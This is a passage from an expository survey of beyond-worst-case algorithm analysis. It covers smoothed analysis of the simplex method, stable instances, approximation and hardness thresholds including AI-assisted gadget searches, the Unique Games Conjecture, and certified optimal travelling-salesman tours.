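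In practice an agent would use a greedy method to find a decomposition. If the decomposition is narrow, the agent can use it to run a fast dynamic program. If it is wide, the agent learns little, because a narrower one may exist. Not knowing k is much less of a problem for Vertex Cover, because the agent can try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With the simple branching method, the last attempt takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.

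Backdoors in SAT formulas can be harder to find than to use. Siam (2026) considers sets of k variables such that every assignment to them leaves a formula whose graph of variables and clauses has no cycles. Once such a set is known, using it takes at most 2^k easy checks. The algorithm in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* finds one in time 2^(2^(O(k))) times the length of the formula. If the constant hidden in O(k) were 1, the first factor would be about four billion for k = 5 and 2 × 10¹⁹ for k = 6. A substantially better dependence on k would give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than even those that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October.

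More formulas have a small backdoor if the remaining formula is allowed to have treewidth 2 rather than required to have no cycles, but Siam proved that finding such a backdoor is W[1]-hard. If a formula has a backdoor of k variables, an older algorithm by Gaspers and Szeider finds one of up to 2^k variables. For k = 10, that can mean 1,024 variables, far too many to try every assignment.

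## Smoothed analysis and stable instances

The numbers in most practical problems, such as travel times and prices, come from measurements or estimates. If an algorithm is slow only when these numbers take very special values, small random errors in them will usually make it fast. *Smoothed analysis* makes this idea precise. Theorists developed it to explain the speed of the simplex method.

### A walk that visits every corner

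A *linear program* is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that limit other weighted sums of those variables. For example, a factory might maximize its profit subject to limits on labour and materials. The points that satisfy the constraints form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best value, some corner of the solid attains it. The *simplex method*, which Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. When several neighbours are better, a *pivot rule* determines which one the method moves to.

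In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which this walk is extremely long. With d variables, the task is to maximize x_d subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and ε·x_(j−1) ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − ε·x_(j−1) for j = 2, …, d,

where ε is between 0 and 1/2. The solid is a slightly squashed cube with 2^d corners. For d = 3 and ε = 1/4, suppose the method starts at (0, 0, 0) and always changes the lowest-numbered variable that improves x₃. The value of x₃ then rises through 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1, so the walk visits all eight corners. The best corner, (0, 0, 1), was next to the starting point all along. With 50 variables, the same rule takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

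Researchers have found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. But in practice, the number of steps is usually roughly proportional to the total number of variables and constraints, as Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2024) note in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*. Linear programming is in P, because other algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The puzzle is why the simplex method is often faster than they are despite its bad worst case.

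### The worst case after a little noise

In the 1970s and 1980s several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average for various kinds of random linear program. But real programs look quite unlike random ones. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise. An adversary picks any input x of size n, and nature then adds a little random noise to each of its numbers. If C_A(x) is the time algorithm A takes on x, its *smoothed complexity* is

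max over x of E_g [ C_A(x + σ‖x‖g) ],

where ‖x‖ measures the size of the numbers in x, g is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and E_g is the average over g. This is a case of Roughgarden's hybrid measure, with one distribution centred on each possible input. As σ approaches zero, the measure approaches the worst case, and if σ is very large, the noise swamps the input and the measure becomes an average case. An algorithm has *polynomial smoothed complexity* if this quantity is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ.

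An algorithm with low smoothed complexity runs fast on most inputs close to any given input, so there is no region in which it is slow on every input. A low average running time over all inputs would not rule out such regions.

Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity under the *shadow vertex* pivot rule. This rule starts at a corner of the feasible region that is optimal for a different objective and gradually changes that objective into the real one, moving whenever a new corner becomes optimal. The corners it visits all lie on the outline of the region's shadow on the plane spanned by the two objectives, so the method takes many steps only if the shadow has many corners.

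A polygon with a million corners evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 shows why noise makes this unlikely. Each corner is moved a random distance of about σ = 0.0001, and a rubber band is then stretched around all the corners. Between two points a distance ℓ apart, the circle bulges only ℓ²/8 beyond the straight line, and noise hides any bulge much smaller than σ. The band's straight stretches are therefore typically about √(8σ) ≈ 0.03 long, so roughly 200 fit around the circle. The bound that Huiberts and colleagues proved for such polygons also grows as 1/√σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

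### Two decades of better bounds

Spielman and Teng's bound on the total number of simplex steps, for d variables and n constraints, was of order n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is about 10²²⁷, although the feasible region has at most 184,756 corners. The bound showed that growth is polynomial, but it was too loose to be used to predict running time.

Deshpande and Spielman improved the analysis in 2005, as did Vershynin in 2009, Dadush and Huiberts in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2019), and later Huiberts, Lee and Zhang. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives the strongest bound. The table lists the leading term of each bound on the number of corners in the shadow, and the size of the factor that depends on the noise.

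| Work | Leading term | Noise factor at σ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ⁻⁶ d³ n | 10²⁴ |
| Deshpande and Spielman | σ⁻² d n² log n | 10⁸ |
| Vershynin | σ⁻⁴ d³ | 10¹⁶ |
| Dadush and Huiberts | σ⁻² d² (log n)^(1/2) | 10⁸ |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 10⁶ |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 100 |

Much of the last improvement comes from randomness in the algorithm. If the shadow plane lines up badly with the solid, the shadow can have many corners close together. Earlier proofs relied on the noise in the data to prevent this. Bach and Huiberts's version of the method instead picks its starting objective at random, which prevents the problem without worsening the bound's dependence on σ.

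They also proved that some noisy programs need at least on the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(1/2) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds for every pivot rule because it bounds the length of the shortest path between two corners. The dependence on the noise is therefore known up to logarithmic factors, but the upper and lower bounds still differ greatly in their dependence on d. The programs in the lower bound have about (4/σ)^d constraints, which is about 10²⁶ for 10 variables and σ = 0.01.

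### The gap between the best and the second best

Noise can also make some NP-hard problems easy. Suppose an agent has to choose some of n items, subject to any constraints at all, so as to maximize the sum of their values. The values are independent random numbers with *density* at most φ, which means that the chance of a value landing in any given interval of length ε is at most φε. A value spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, for example, has density 10. The *winner gap* is the difference between the best permitted choice and the second best. Beier and Vöcking, in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization*, bounded the chance that it is very small, by an argument that takes four steps:

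1. Pick one item i and fix the values of all the others.
2. Among the permitted choices that include i, the best one does not depend on the value of i, which adds the same amount to all of them. Among the choices without i, the best one does not depend on it either.
3. The difference between these two choices is therefore the value of i plus a constant. It is smaller than ε in either direction only if the value of i lands in a certain interval of length 2ε, which has probability at most 2φε.
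4. The best and second-best choices overall differ in at least one item. For that item, they are the two choices just compared. So if the winner gap is smaller than ε, at least one of n unlikely events has happened.

The probability of a winner gap smaller than ε is therefore at most 2nφε. With n = 100, φ = 10 and ε = 0.00001, this is 2 per cent. Such a low probability is surprising because there may be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, permitted choices with values between 0 and 100. If the values were spread evenly, any interval of length 0.00001 would contain about 10²³ of them. They are closely packed in the middle of the range, but hardly ever at the top.

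If the gap between the best and second-best choices is reasonably large, the algorithm can round the numbers. Rounding each value down to b binary places changes the difference between any two choices by less than n/2^b. For n = 100 and b = 24 this is about 0.000006, so if the gap is at least 0.00001, rounding does not change which choice is best. If the original values lie between 0 and 1, the rounded values are whole multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so an algorithm can treat them as integers up to about 17 million.

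This helps with any problem that has a *pseudopolynomial* algorithm, one whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers rather than in how many digits they have. An example is *Knapsack*, where the agent wants the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A standard algorithm records the lightest way to reach each possible total value. For 100 items with rounded values, this takes at most about 10¹¹ updates, which is feasible, unlike trying all 10³⁰ subsets.

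If the noise is in a constraint, such as the items' weights, rounding could let in a better choice that slightly exceeds the limit. Beier and Vöcking proved that this is also unlikely, though their bound on the probability grows as n² instead of n. Their algorithm does not need to know the gap in advance. It computes an answer with few digits, checks whether the remaining digits could change it, and adds more digits if they could.

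However, the noise must not affect the objective and the constraints in the same way. In Knapsack instances where every item's value equals its weight, for example, the gaps can be exponentially small even when the numbers are random.

### What noise cannot remove

Beier and Vöcking's main theorem applies to problems with n yes-or-no choices and noise in the objective, some of the constraints, or both. Such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity if and only if it has a pseudopolynomial algorithm, which may be randomized. Their definition of polynomial smoothed complexity required only that the algorithm be fast with reasonable probability. *Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin and Teng, 2009) extended the theorem to a stricter definition, which requires the expected running time to be polynomial.

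One direction of the theorem is the rounding argument. The other implies that noise does not help with *strongly NP-hard* problems, which stay NP-hard even if all their numbers are small integers. The travelling salesman problem is one of these. For example, we can test whether a graph with 100 cities has a Hamiltonian circuit by setting the distance between two cities to 1 if a line joins them and to 2 if not, then finding the shortest tour. Its length is 100 if the graph has such a circuit and at least 101 otherwise. Adding a random amount between 0 and 0.005 to every distance lengthens any tour by at most 0.5, so the graph has a circuit exactly when the shortest noisy tour has length at most 100.5.

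The same argument works for any number of cities n if the noise on each distance is at most 1/(2n). The noise then has density φ = 2n, so an algorithm with expected running time polynomial in n and φ would solve an NP-hard problem in expected time polynomial in n alone. Every problem in NP would then have a randomized algorithm that never errs and takes polynomial time on average, which most theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP. Noise therefore removes hardness that depends on the exact digits of the numbers, but not hardness that comes from which cities have roads between them. Noise in the payoffs does not appear to make Nash equilibria easy to compute either.

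The theorem also assumes continuous noise in real numbers. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2022), which studies the complexity of determining election winners, points out that the theorem does not cover problems whose inputs are rankings, because rankings are discrete. A 3-SAT formula has no real numbers to perturb either, so Beier and Vöcking's result does not explain the success of SAT solvers. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) proves a version of the gap lemmas for discrete distributions, but these are still distributions over numbers.

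Theorists add noise to the structure itself by using *semi-random models*, in which the input is partly adversarial and partly random. For example, an adversary might divide the points of a graph into k colour classes and decide, for each pair of points from different classes, whether to join them. Each decision is then reversed with a small probability. The graph can always be coloured with k colours, but the algorithm isn't given the classes. Blum and Spencer designed a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a colouring in a model of this kind. Feige and Kilian later did the same for several related problems, and showed that much stronger results would contradict standard assumptions in complexity theory.

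A semi-random model is a better test than a purely random graph, because an algorithm for random graphs can rely on statistical regularities that an adversary can distort, such as how many neighbours each point has. But the graph must still contain enough randomness, and anyone applying the result to a real network has to judge whether it does. Some learning theorists place similar limits on adversaries who choose examples one after another.

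### Fast routes to a local optimum

Smoothed analysis also explains the speed of some methods that do not try to find the best solution. The *k-means method* sorts data points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating until nothing changes. Manthey and Röglin's *Smoothed Analysis* explains that the method can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but only polynomially many on average if the data contain Gaussian noise. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. With noise, a long run of tiny decreases is very unlikely, because some point that changes cluster will probably lie well away from the boundary between clusters.

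The bound is of order n³⁴k³⁴d⁸(log n)⁴/σ⁶ for n points in d dimensions, which is again too large to predict running times in practice. Englert, Röglin and Vöcking proved a similar result for *2-opt*, which improves a travelling salesman's tour by replacing two legs with two others that are shorter in total, until no such exchange shortens the tour. 2-opt can take exponentially many exchanges in the worst case, but only polynomially many on average when noise is added to the input.

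This does not conflict with Beier and Vöcking's theorem, even though the travelling salesman problem is strongly NP-hard, because the noise only guarantees that both methods soon stop at a *local optimum*. No single step can improve a local optimum, but it may be much worse than the best solution.

For Knapsack, smoothed analysis led to a better algorithm. A set of items is *Pareto-optimal* if no other set is at least as valuable and at least as light, and strictly better in one of these respects. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one by one and keeps only the Pareto-optimal sets. Their number can be exponential in the worst case, but if the values have density at most φ, the expected number is of order n²φ. Beier and Vöcking combined this algorithm with the best earlier heuristics. Manthey and Röglin report that the combination was orders of magnitude faster than those heuristics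 on several kinds of random instance.

### The objection from real software

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) argues that smoothed analysis doesn't explain the speed of the simplex method. Huiberts, a co-author, proved several of the bounds above. The paper makes three main points about the data.

Most real linear programs are very *sparse*, with fewer than 0.1 per cent of their coefficients non-zero. Gaussian noise makes every coefficient non-zero. Spielman and Teng noticed this problem and suggested perturbing only the non-zero coefficients, but the slow inputs then remain slow. In the Klee–Minty program, the copies of ε need not be equal, so if they all start at 1/4, small changes to the non-zero coefficients do not shorten the simplex method's walk.

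The theory also predicts that more noise makes the method faster. Software manuals instead recommend keeping noise low, because rounding coefficients to low precision tends to slow solvers down.

Finally, the noise changes each coefficient independently. One constraint in PILOT4, a standard test program, has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819, which look like imprecise measurements. Yet if each of these changes independently by just 0.1 per cent, the original solution violates the constraint by an average of 150 per cent of the required amount. The coefficients apparently depend on each other in ways that independent noise does not preserve.

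Bach and colleagues therefore started from the software. They read the source code of two open-source solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and interviewed developers. Solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, and many of them use this freedom to shift the limits or the objective by small random amounts before or during the search. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method which does this takes an expected number of steps of order

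d · √( (d · ln n · M / η) · L ),

where η is the size of the random shifts, M is the average width of the solid over all directions, and L is a logarithmic factor. The constraint coefficients stay exactly as the user wrote them, so the result covers sparse programs. The noise is now part of the algorithm, and nothing depends on whether the data are noisy.

This explanation is more convincing but still incomplete. With 1,000 variables, 2,000 constraints, a solid as wide as a unit cube and shifts that match a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about a billion steps even without L and the hidden constant, whereas a few thousand would be typical in practice. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, but Dadush and Huiberts say that a different rule, dual steepest edge, dominates in integer programming. The argument also requires M to be small. In one standard collection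 of test programs, most of the solids that Bach and colleagues could measure were narrower than a unit cube of the same dimension. In an older collection, 6 of 58 had widths above a million, which they suspect is due to poor scaling.

### Instances with a clear winner

In *Are Stable Instances Easy?*, Bilu and Linial argue that in many practical situations, an instance is only of interest if its best solution survives small changes in the data. If measurement errors could change the answer, the exact optimum of the measured numbers means little. They call an instance *γ-stable* if its best solution remains the only best one whenever each number is multiplied by any factor between 1 and γ.

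They studied *Max-Cut*, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight. In a triangle with weights 10, 8 and 1, the best division cuts the two heavier lines. It stays the best unless the lightest line becomes at least as heavy as one of the others. That would require multiplying its weight by at least 8, so the instance is γ-stable for every γ below 8. With weights 10, 8 and 7, it is γ-stable only for γ below 8/7, or about 1.14.

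Stability is a much stronger condition than a winner gap. In the example with 100 items, noise guaranteed a gap of at least 0.00001 with 98 per cent probability. If the best choice is worth 50, a gap of that size guarantees only that the best choice stays the same under changes of about one part in five million.

The early algorithms for stable Max-Cut needed γ to grow at least as fast as √n, where n is the number of points. For 10,000 points, the best division would have to remain the best after changes by a factor of roughly 100. Bilu and Linial conjectured that a constant γ would be enough, and *Center-based Clustering under Perturbation Stability* proved a similar result for clustering problems in which each cluster has a centre. Angelidakis, Makarychev and Makarychev reduced the required factor to 2 in *Algorithms for Stable and Perturbation-resilient Problems*. In a clustering this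 stable, every point is more than twice as far from any other centre as from its own. Each point is therefore closer to its own centre than to any point in another cluster, which makes the clusters much easier to find.

Independent Set and Vertex Cover behave very differently as parameterized problems, but they are equally hard on γ-stable instances. *Bilu-Linial Stability, Certified Algorithms and the Independent Set Problem* notes that an algorithm for γ-stable instances of one also solves γ-stable instances of the other. If no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, a simple greedy method finds the best independent set in every Δ-stable instance. Ideally, an algorithm would work for γ just above 1. Theorists do not expect one for γ = 1 itself, where an instance need only have a unique best solution.

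The computer scientist Shai Ben-David objects that these theorems require far more stability than real data show. Customers or documents rarely fall into groups so distinct that each customer or document is twice as far from every other group's centre as from its own. When they do, almost any method will find the groups, so the theorems do little to explain why k-means and similar methods also do well on less clear-cut data. A guarantee for γ = 1.1 would be more relevant, but none is known for many problems.

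*Certified algorithms* do not assume that the instance is stable. They return a solution and a changed version of the instance, in which each number has grown by a factor of at most γ and the solution is exactly optimal. If the original instance is γ-stable, the solution is optimal for it too. If it isn't, but the agent's numbers may be wrong by a factor of γ, the solution could still be optimal for the true numbers. In a maximization problem, the solution is also worth at least 1/γ of the optimum.

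## Approximation guarantees, inapproximability and measured solution quality

An agent that can't find the best solution may accept one that is provably close to it. Many algorithms guarantee such a solution without any assumption about noise or stability. An algorithm has *approximation ratio* α for a minimization problem if, on every instance, the value of its solution is at most α times the minimum. For a maximization problem, the value must be at least α times the maximum. With a ratio of 2, an agent might spend up to twice as much as necessary, and with a ratio of 0.5, it might earn only half the possible profit. This is still a worst-case standard, because a single instance outside the bound is enough to break the guarantee.

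### Two guarantees with short proofs

Vertex Cover is the problem of placing the fewest cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. A simple algorithm achieves ratio 2. It picks any street without a camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street has one. No two of the picked streets share a junction, because a street that touches an earlier pick already has a camera. If the algorithm picks m streets, every valid placement therefore needs at least m cameras, one for each picked street. The algorithm uses 2m cameras, which is at most twice the minimum.

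The proof compares the solution with m, a lower bound on the optimum that the algorithm finds along the way, so it works without knowing the optimum itself. The analysis is also tight, because if 500 streets connect 1,000 junctions in separate pairs, the algorithm places 1,000 cameras where 500 would do. No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation ratio of 1.99 or better.

MAX-3SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. Suppose each clause contains three different variables, and each variable is set by a fair coin toss. A clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8. Expected values add up even when clauses share variables, so the assignment satisfies 7m/8 of the m clauses on average. The optimum is at most m, so the expected number of satisfied clauses is at least 7/8 of the optimum.

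A deterministic algorithm can achieve this ratio. It sets the variables one at a time, choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if coin tosses set the rest. The expectation before each choice is the average of the expectations for the two values, so choosing the higher one never lowers it. Once every variable is set, the expectation is the number of satisfied clauses.

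On the four-clause formula from the first section, the expected number of satisfied clauses starts at 3.5 and is still 3.5 after the algorithm sets x and y to true. The algorithm then sets z to false, which satisfies all four clauses, because setting it to true would satisfy only three. If a formula contains all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, every assignment satisfies exactly seven, so no algorithm can do better than 7/8.

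### From any accuracy to almost none

NP-hard problems differ widely in how well an algorithm can approximate them. The table lists the best known polynomial-time guarantees and the ratios that are NP-hard to guarantee. ε is any positive constant.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1 − ε | exactly 1 |
| Travelling salesman with triangle inequality | 1.5 − 10⁻³⁴ | less than 111/110 (1.009) |
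| Vertex Cover | 2 | less than √2 (1.414) |
| Set Cover with n elements | about ln n | (1 − ε) ln n |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 | more than 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | more than 16/17 (0.941) |
| Clique with n points | little more than 1/n | 1/n^(1−ε) |

For Knapsack with n items, an algorithm can round each value down to a multiple of ε/n times the largest value. Each item loses less than one such multiple, so the total loss is less than ε times the largest value. If every item fits on its own, the optimum is at least the largest value, so the loss is also less than ε times the optimum. With 100 items and ε = 0.01, the standard algorithm takes about 10⁸ updates on the rounded values.

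The travelling salesman problem has a good guarantee only if the distances obey the *triangle inequality*, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct trip. Without it, no constant ratio is possible unless P = NP. The test for Hamiltonian circuits from the previous section shows why if the distance between two of the n cities is set to 1,000n, instead of 2, when no line joins them. The shortest tour then has length n if the graph has a circuit and more than 1,000n otherwise, so an algorithm with ratio 1,000 could determine whether the graph has a circuit. With the triangle inequality, the best guarantee had been 1.5 since 1976. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) gives the current one as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁴.

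For Max-Cut, assigning each point to one of two groups by a coin toss cuts half the lines between points on average. Goemans and Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. It uses a *semidefinite program*, a relative of the linear program, to efficiently find a direction for each point in a space of many dimensions, so that joined points face as far apart as possible overall. It then splits the space with a random plane through the centre and groups the points by which side they fall on.

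If two joined points face directions an angle θ apart, the random plane separates them with probability θ/π, while their line contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the semidefinite program's objective. These contributions add up to at least the size of the best cut, because any real division is a special case in which all directions are equal or opposite. The ratio of the probability to the contribution is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) improves the resulting guarantee by an amount of order 1/(d log d) for graphs in which no point has more than d neighbours.

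*Set Cover* is the problem of picking the fewest sets that together contain all n elements, such as the fewest fire stations that can reach every district. The greedy algorithm always picks the set that covers the most uncovered elements. If k sets are enough, one of them covers at least 1/k of the remaining elements. After t picks, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t elements are left, which is less than 1 once t reaches k ln n. For a million districts, the greedy algorithm may use up to 14 times as many stations as necessary, and Dinur and Steurer showed in 2014 that guaranteeing a substantially better ratio is NP-hard.

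Clique is among the hardest problems to approximate. Any single point is a clique of size 1, which gives a ratio of at least 1/n on a graph with n points, and guaranteeing a much better ratio is NP-hard. The same is true of Independent Set, even though the points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set and Vertex Cover can be approximated with ratio 2. If the smallest vertex cover of a 1,000-point graph has 500 points, an algorithm with ratio 2 may return all 1,000, leaving an empty independent set when one of size 500 exists. A reduction that preserves exact solutions therefore may not preserve approximation guarantees.

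### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

An ordinary NP-hardness proof says little about approximation. It may translate a "no" instance into an unsatisfiable formula in which some assignment still satisfies every clause but one. The *PCP theorem*, from 1992, closes this loophole. It states that for some constant ε > 0 there is a polynomial-time translation of 3-SAT formulas into other 3-SAT formulas, such that

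- a satisfiable formula becomes a satisfiable formula, and
- an unsatisfiable formula becomes one in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses.

An algorithm with a ratio above 1 − ε could tell the two cases apart, so it would solve 3-SAT.

PCP stands for *probabilistically checkable proof*. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but a false proof may violate only one clause, and someone who checks a few clauses at random will probably miss it. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite such proofs, using error-correcting codes, so that errors show up almost everywhere. A checker then tosses about log n coins, reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, and accepts every correct proof while rejecting any false one at least half the time.

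The checker's coin tosses have only polynomially many outcomes, so a program can list every check that the checker might make. Turning each bit of the proof into a variable and each check into a few clauses produces a formula with the required gap.

Håstad made the gap as large as possible in 1997. His checker reads three bits and tests whether their sum is odd or even, so the checks form a system of equations x + y + z = 0 or 1 modulo 2. For any δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − δ of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than 1/2 + δ. The second fraction cannot go below 1/2, because random guessing satisfies half of the equations on average. The first must stay below 1, because Gaussian elimination quickly solves any system in which all the equations can hold.

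The optimality of 7/8 for MAX-3SAT follows from replacing each equation with four clauses. An equation rules out four of the eight assignments to its three variables, and each clause excludes one of those four. An assignment that satisfies the equation therefore satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates it satisfies exactly three. In nearly solvable systems, some assignment satisfies almost all the clauses. In the others, the best assignment satisfies about ½ · 1 + ½ · ¾ = 7/8 of them. An algorithm with ratio 0.876 could distinguish the two cases, so coin tossing achieves the best possible worst-case ratio if P ≠ NP. The argument does not use the exponential time hypothesis, so the refutations announced in October 2026 do not affect it.

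### Gadgets found by computer

The four clauses that replace an equation form a *gadget*, a small instance of the target problem that represents one constraint of the original. For many problems, finding a better gadget is enough to prove a stronger threshold. One is *MAX-k-CUT*, which generalises Max-Cut from two colours to k. The task is to colour the points of a graph with k colours so that as many lines as possible join points of different colours.

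Nagda and colleagues searched for gadgets with *AlphaEvolve*, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that constructs gadgets. A second program, the *verifier*, scores each gadget by the hardness ratio that the gadget would prove. The model then proposes a new version of the first program based on the earlier attempts.

Scoring was the bottleneck, because the verifier has to find the best colourings. The gadget for four colours has 19 points, and so 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, possible colourings. Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to improve the verifier as well, making it about 10,000 times faster. Some candidate verifiers were fast only because they were wrong, so the researchers tested candidates on sample graphs, had another language model judge the code, and inspected the results themselves. They checked the final gadgets by brute force, so their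 theorems do not depend on the fast verifiers.

The search lowered the ratio that is NP-hard to beat for MAX-4-CUT from 0.9883 to 0.987. For MAX-3-CUT it gave 55/57 (about 0.965), which is weaker than the 16/17 (about 0.941) that other researchers proved in 2012 by a different method. For the travelling salesman problem, it raised the ratio that is NP-hard to beat from 117/116 to 111/110.

A year later, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (Ni, 2026) strengthened both results on cuts, using gadgets small enough to check by hand. The new ratios are 27/29 (0.931) for three colours and 45/47 (0.957) for four. The three-colour proof starts from equations of the form x + y + z = t modulo 3, with equally many equations for each of t = 0, 1 and 2. Random guessing satisfies a third of these equations, and Håstad proved that doing better is NP-hard even when nearly all of them can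 be satisfied together.

For t = 0, Ni kept AlphaEvolve's gadget, which has 18 lines. A colouring can cut all 18 if the equation holds and at most 16 if it doesn't. For t = 1 and t = 2, Ni used a triangle on the three variables, with lines of weight 1, and a fourth point joined to each corner by a line of weight 3. The best cut has weight 11 (2 + 9) if exactly two corners share a colour, and weight 9 if all three match (0 + 9) or all differ (3 + 6). With colours numbered 0, 1 and 2, exactly two corners match when their colours sum to 1 or 2 modulo 3.

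The gadget can't distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of 2, but this does little harm. Swapping colours 1 and 2 everywhere gives another assignment with the two sums exchanged. If no assignment satisfies more than about a third of the equations, the original and the swapped assignment together satisfy at most about two thirds. Ni counted the first gadget twice. The average cut per equation is then about (36 + 11 + 11)/3 = 58/3 if nearly all the equations can hold, and at most about 18 if only a third can, a ratio of 27/29.

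Ni also proved that no gadget can give a better ratio for MAX-3-CUT from these equations by this kind of analysis. An AI system found the arguments and drafted the paper under Ni's direction. The best known algorithms guarantee only 0.836 for three colours and 0.857 for four, which leaves a wide range of ratios that no known algorithm achieves and no one has proved NP-hard to achieve.

### Thresholds that rest on the Unique Games Conjecture

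Max-Cut and Vertex Cover have similar gaps between the best known approximation ratio and the proven hardness bound (0.878 and 0.941 for Max-Cut, 2 and √2 for Vertex Cover). Both gaps would close if Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture is true.

A *Unique Games* instance is a graph whose points are to be coloured with k colours. Each line has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other, and the goal is to obey as many rules as possible. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point, because the rules then determine the colours of all the points connected to it. This method breaks down if even a few rules must be broken, because one broken rule can make every colour derived from it wrong. The *Unique Games Conjecture*, as stated in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), is that for any ε > 0, and some number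 of colours that may depend on ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from those in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction ε.

Khot and three colleagues showed that if the conjecture holds, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. Raghavendra extended this in 2008 to every *constraint satisfaction problem*, where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a fixed type as possible. If the conjecture holds, a semidefinite program followed by suitable random rounding achieves the best ratio possible in polynomial time for each of these problems. The conjecture also implies that Buhai and colleagues' gain for graphs with few neighbours per point is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

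The conjecture may now have been proved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof, with a formal version in Lean, among 722 AI-written manuscripts. Xie (2026) surveyed the release in *What the Machine Invented* but did not recompile any of the Lean files, and notes that none of the manuscripts had passed peer review. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 7 October that he was fairly sure the proof was correct, but that apparently nobody had understood it yet. Later that month, Buhai and colleagues still stated their hardness result as depending on the conjecture, and added that it would need only a weaker assumption if OpenAI's proof is correct.

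*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), by Minzer, Fei and Wang, gives a human proof of a weaker result. They had been working on it for years and published within three days of hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. One consequence, described in Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), is that even if a graph can be coloured with three colours, finding a colouring with any larger fixed number is NP-hard. In the exam timetable example, knowing that a three-slot timetable exists doesn't make it easy to find one with 100 slots, at least in the worst case.

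Unique Games would still be easier than many NP-hard problems even if the Unique Games Conjecture were proved. Arora, Barak and Steurer gave an algorithm that finds good colourings in time exponential in n^δ, where δ can be very small if some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules. Any reduction from 3-SAT to Unique Games must therefore produce far larger instances, unless 3-SAT is much easier than most theorists believe.

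### Tours with a proof of quality

Solvers do far better than the worst-case guarantees on many instances in practice, and for the travelling salesman problem they can also prove how good their tours are. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a 178-day round trip that a team found and proved optimal in 2025. Based on a table of 3.4 billion walking times, no other order of stops would save even one second. The page contrasts this with a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities, which assumes the computer must check every tour.

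The proof uses a linear program that assigns each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1. The values of the links at each stop must add up to 2. A tour satisfies this rule when its own links have the value 1 and all others have 0. The minimum total length, with each link weighted by its value, is therefore a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

At first the bound is loose, partly because the solution may consist of many separate loops. The solver then adds the rule that the links leaving any group of stops must add up to at least two. There are about 2^81,998 such groups, but the solver adds the rule only for those that violate it. It then adds other rules that every tour satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. When this stops helping, it *branches* by picking a link and computing separate bounds for tours with and without it.

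University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun found the Korean tour with a heuristic program within about a day. Proving it optimal took about 44 years of processor time and wasn't finished until March. The search tree had 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments in 2021, because the team put more work into each bound. The team asks whether it was just lucky with this instance, but it can't run enough such computations to find out.

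The largest instance anyone has solved to optimality is slightly bigger, with 85,900 points. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the points come from a chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, and the computation ran in 2005 and 2006.

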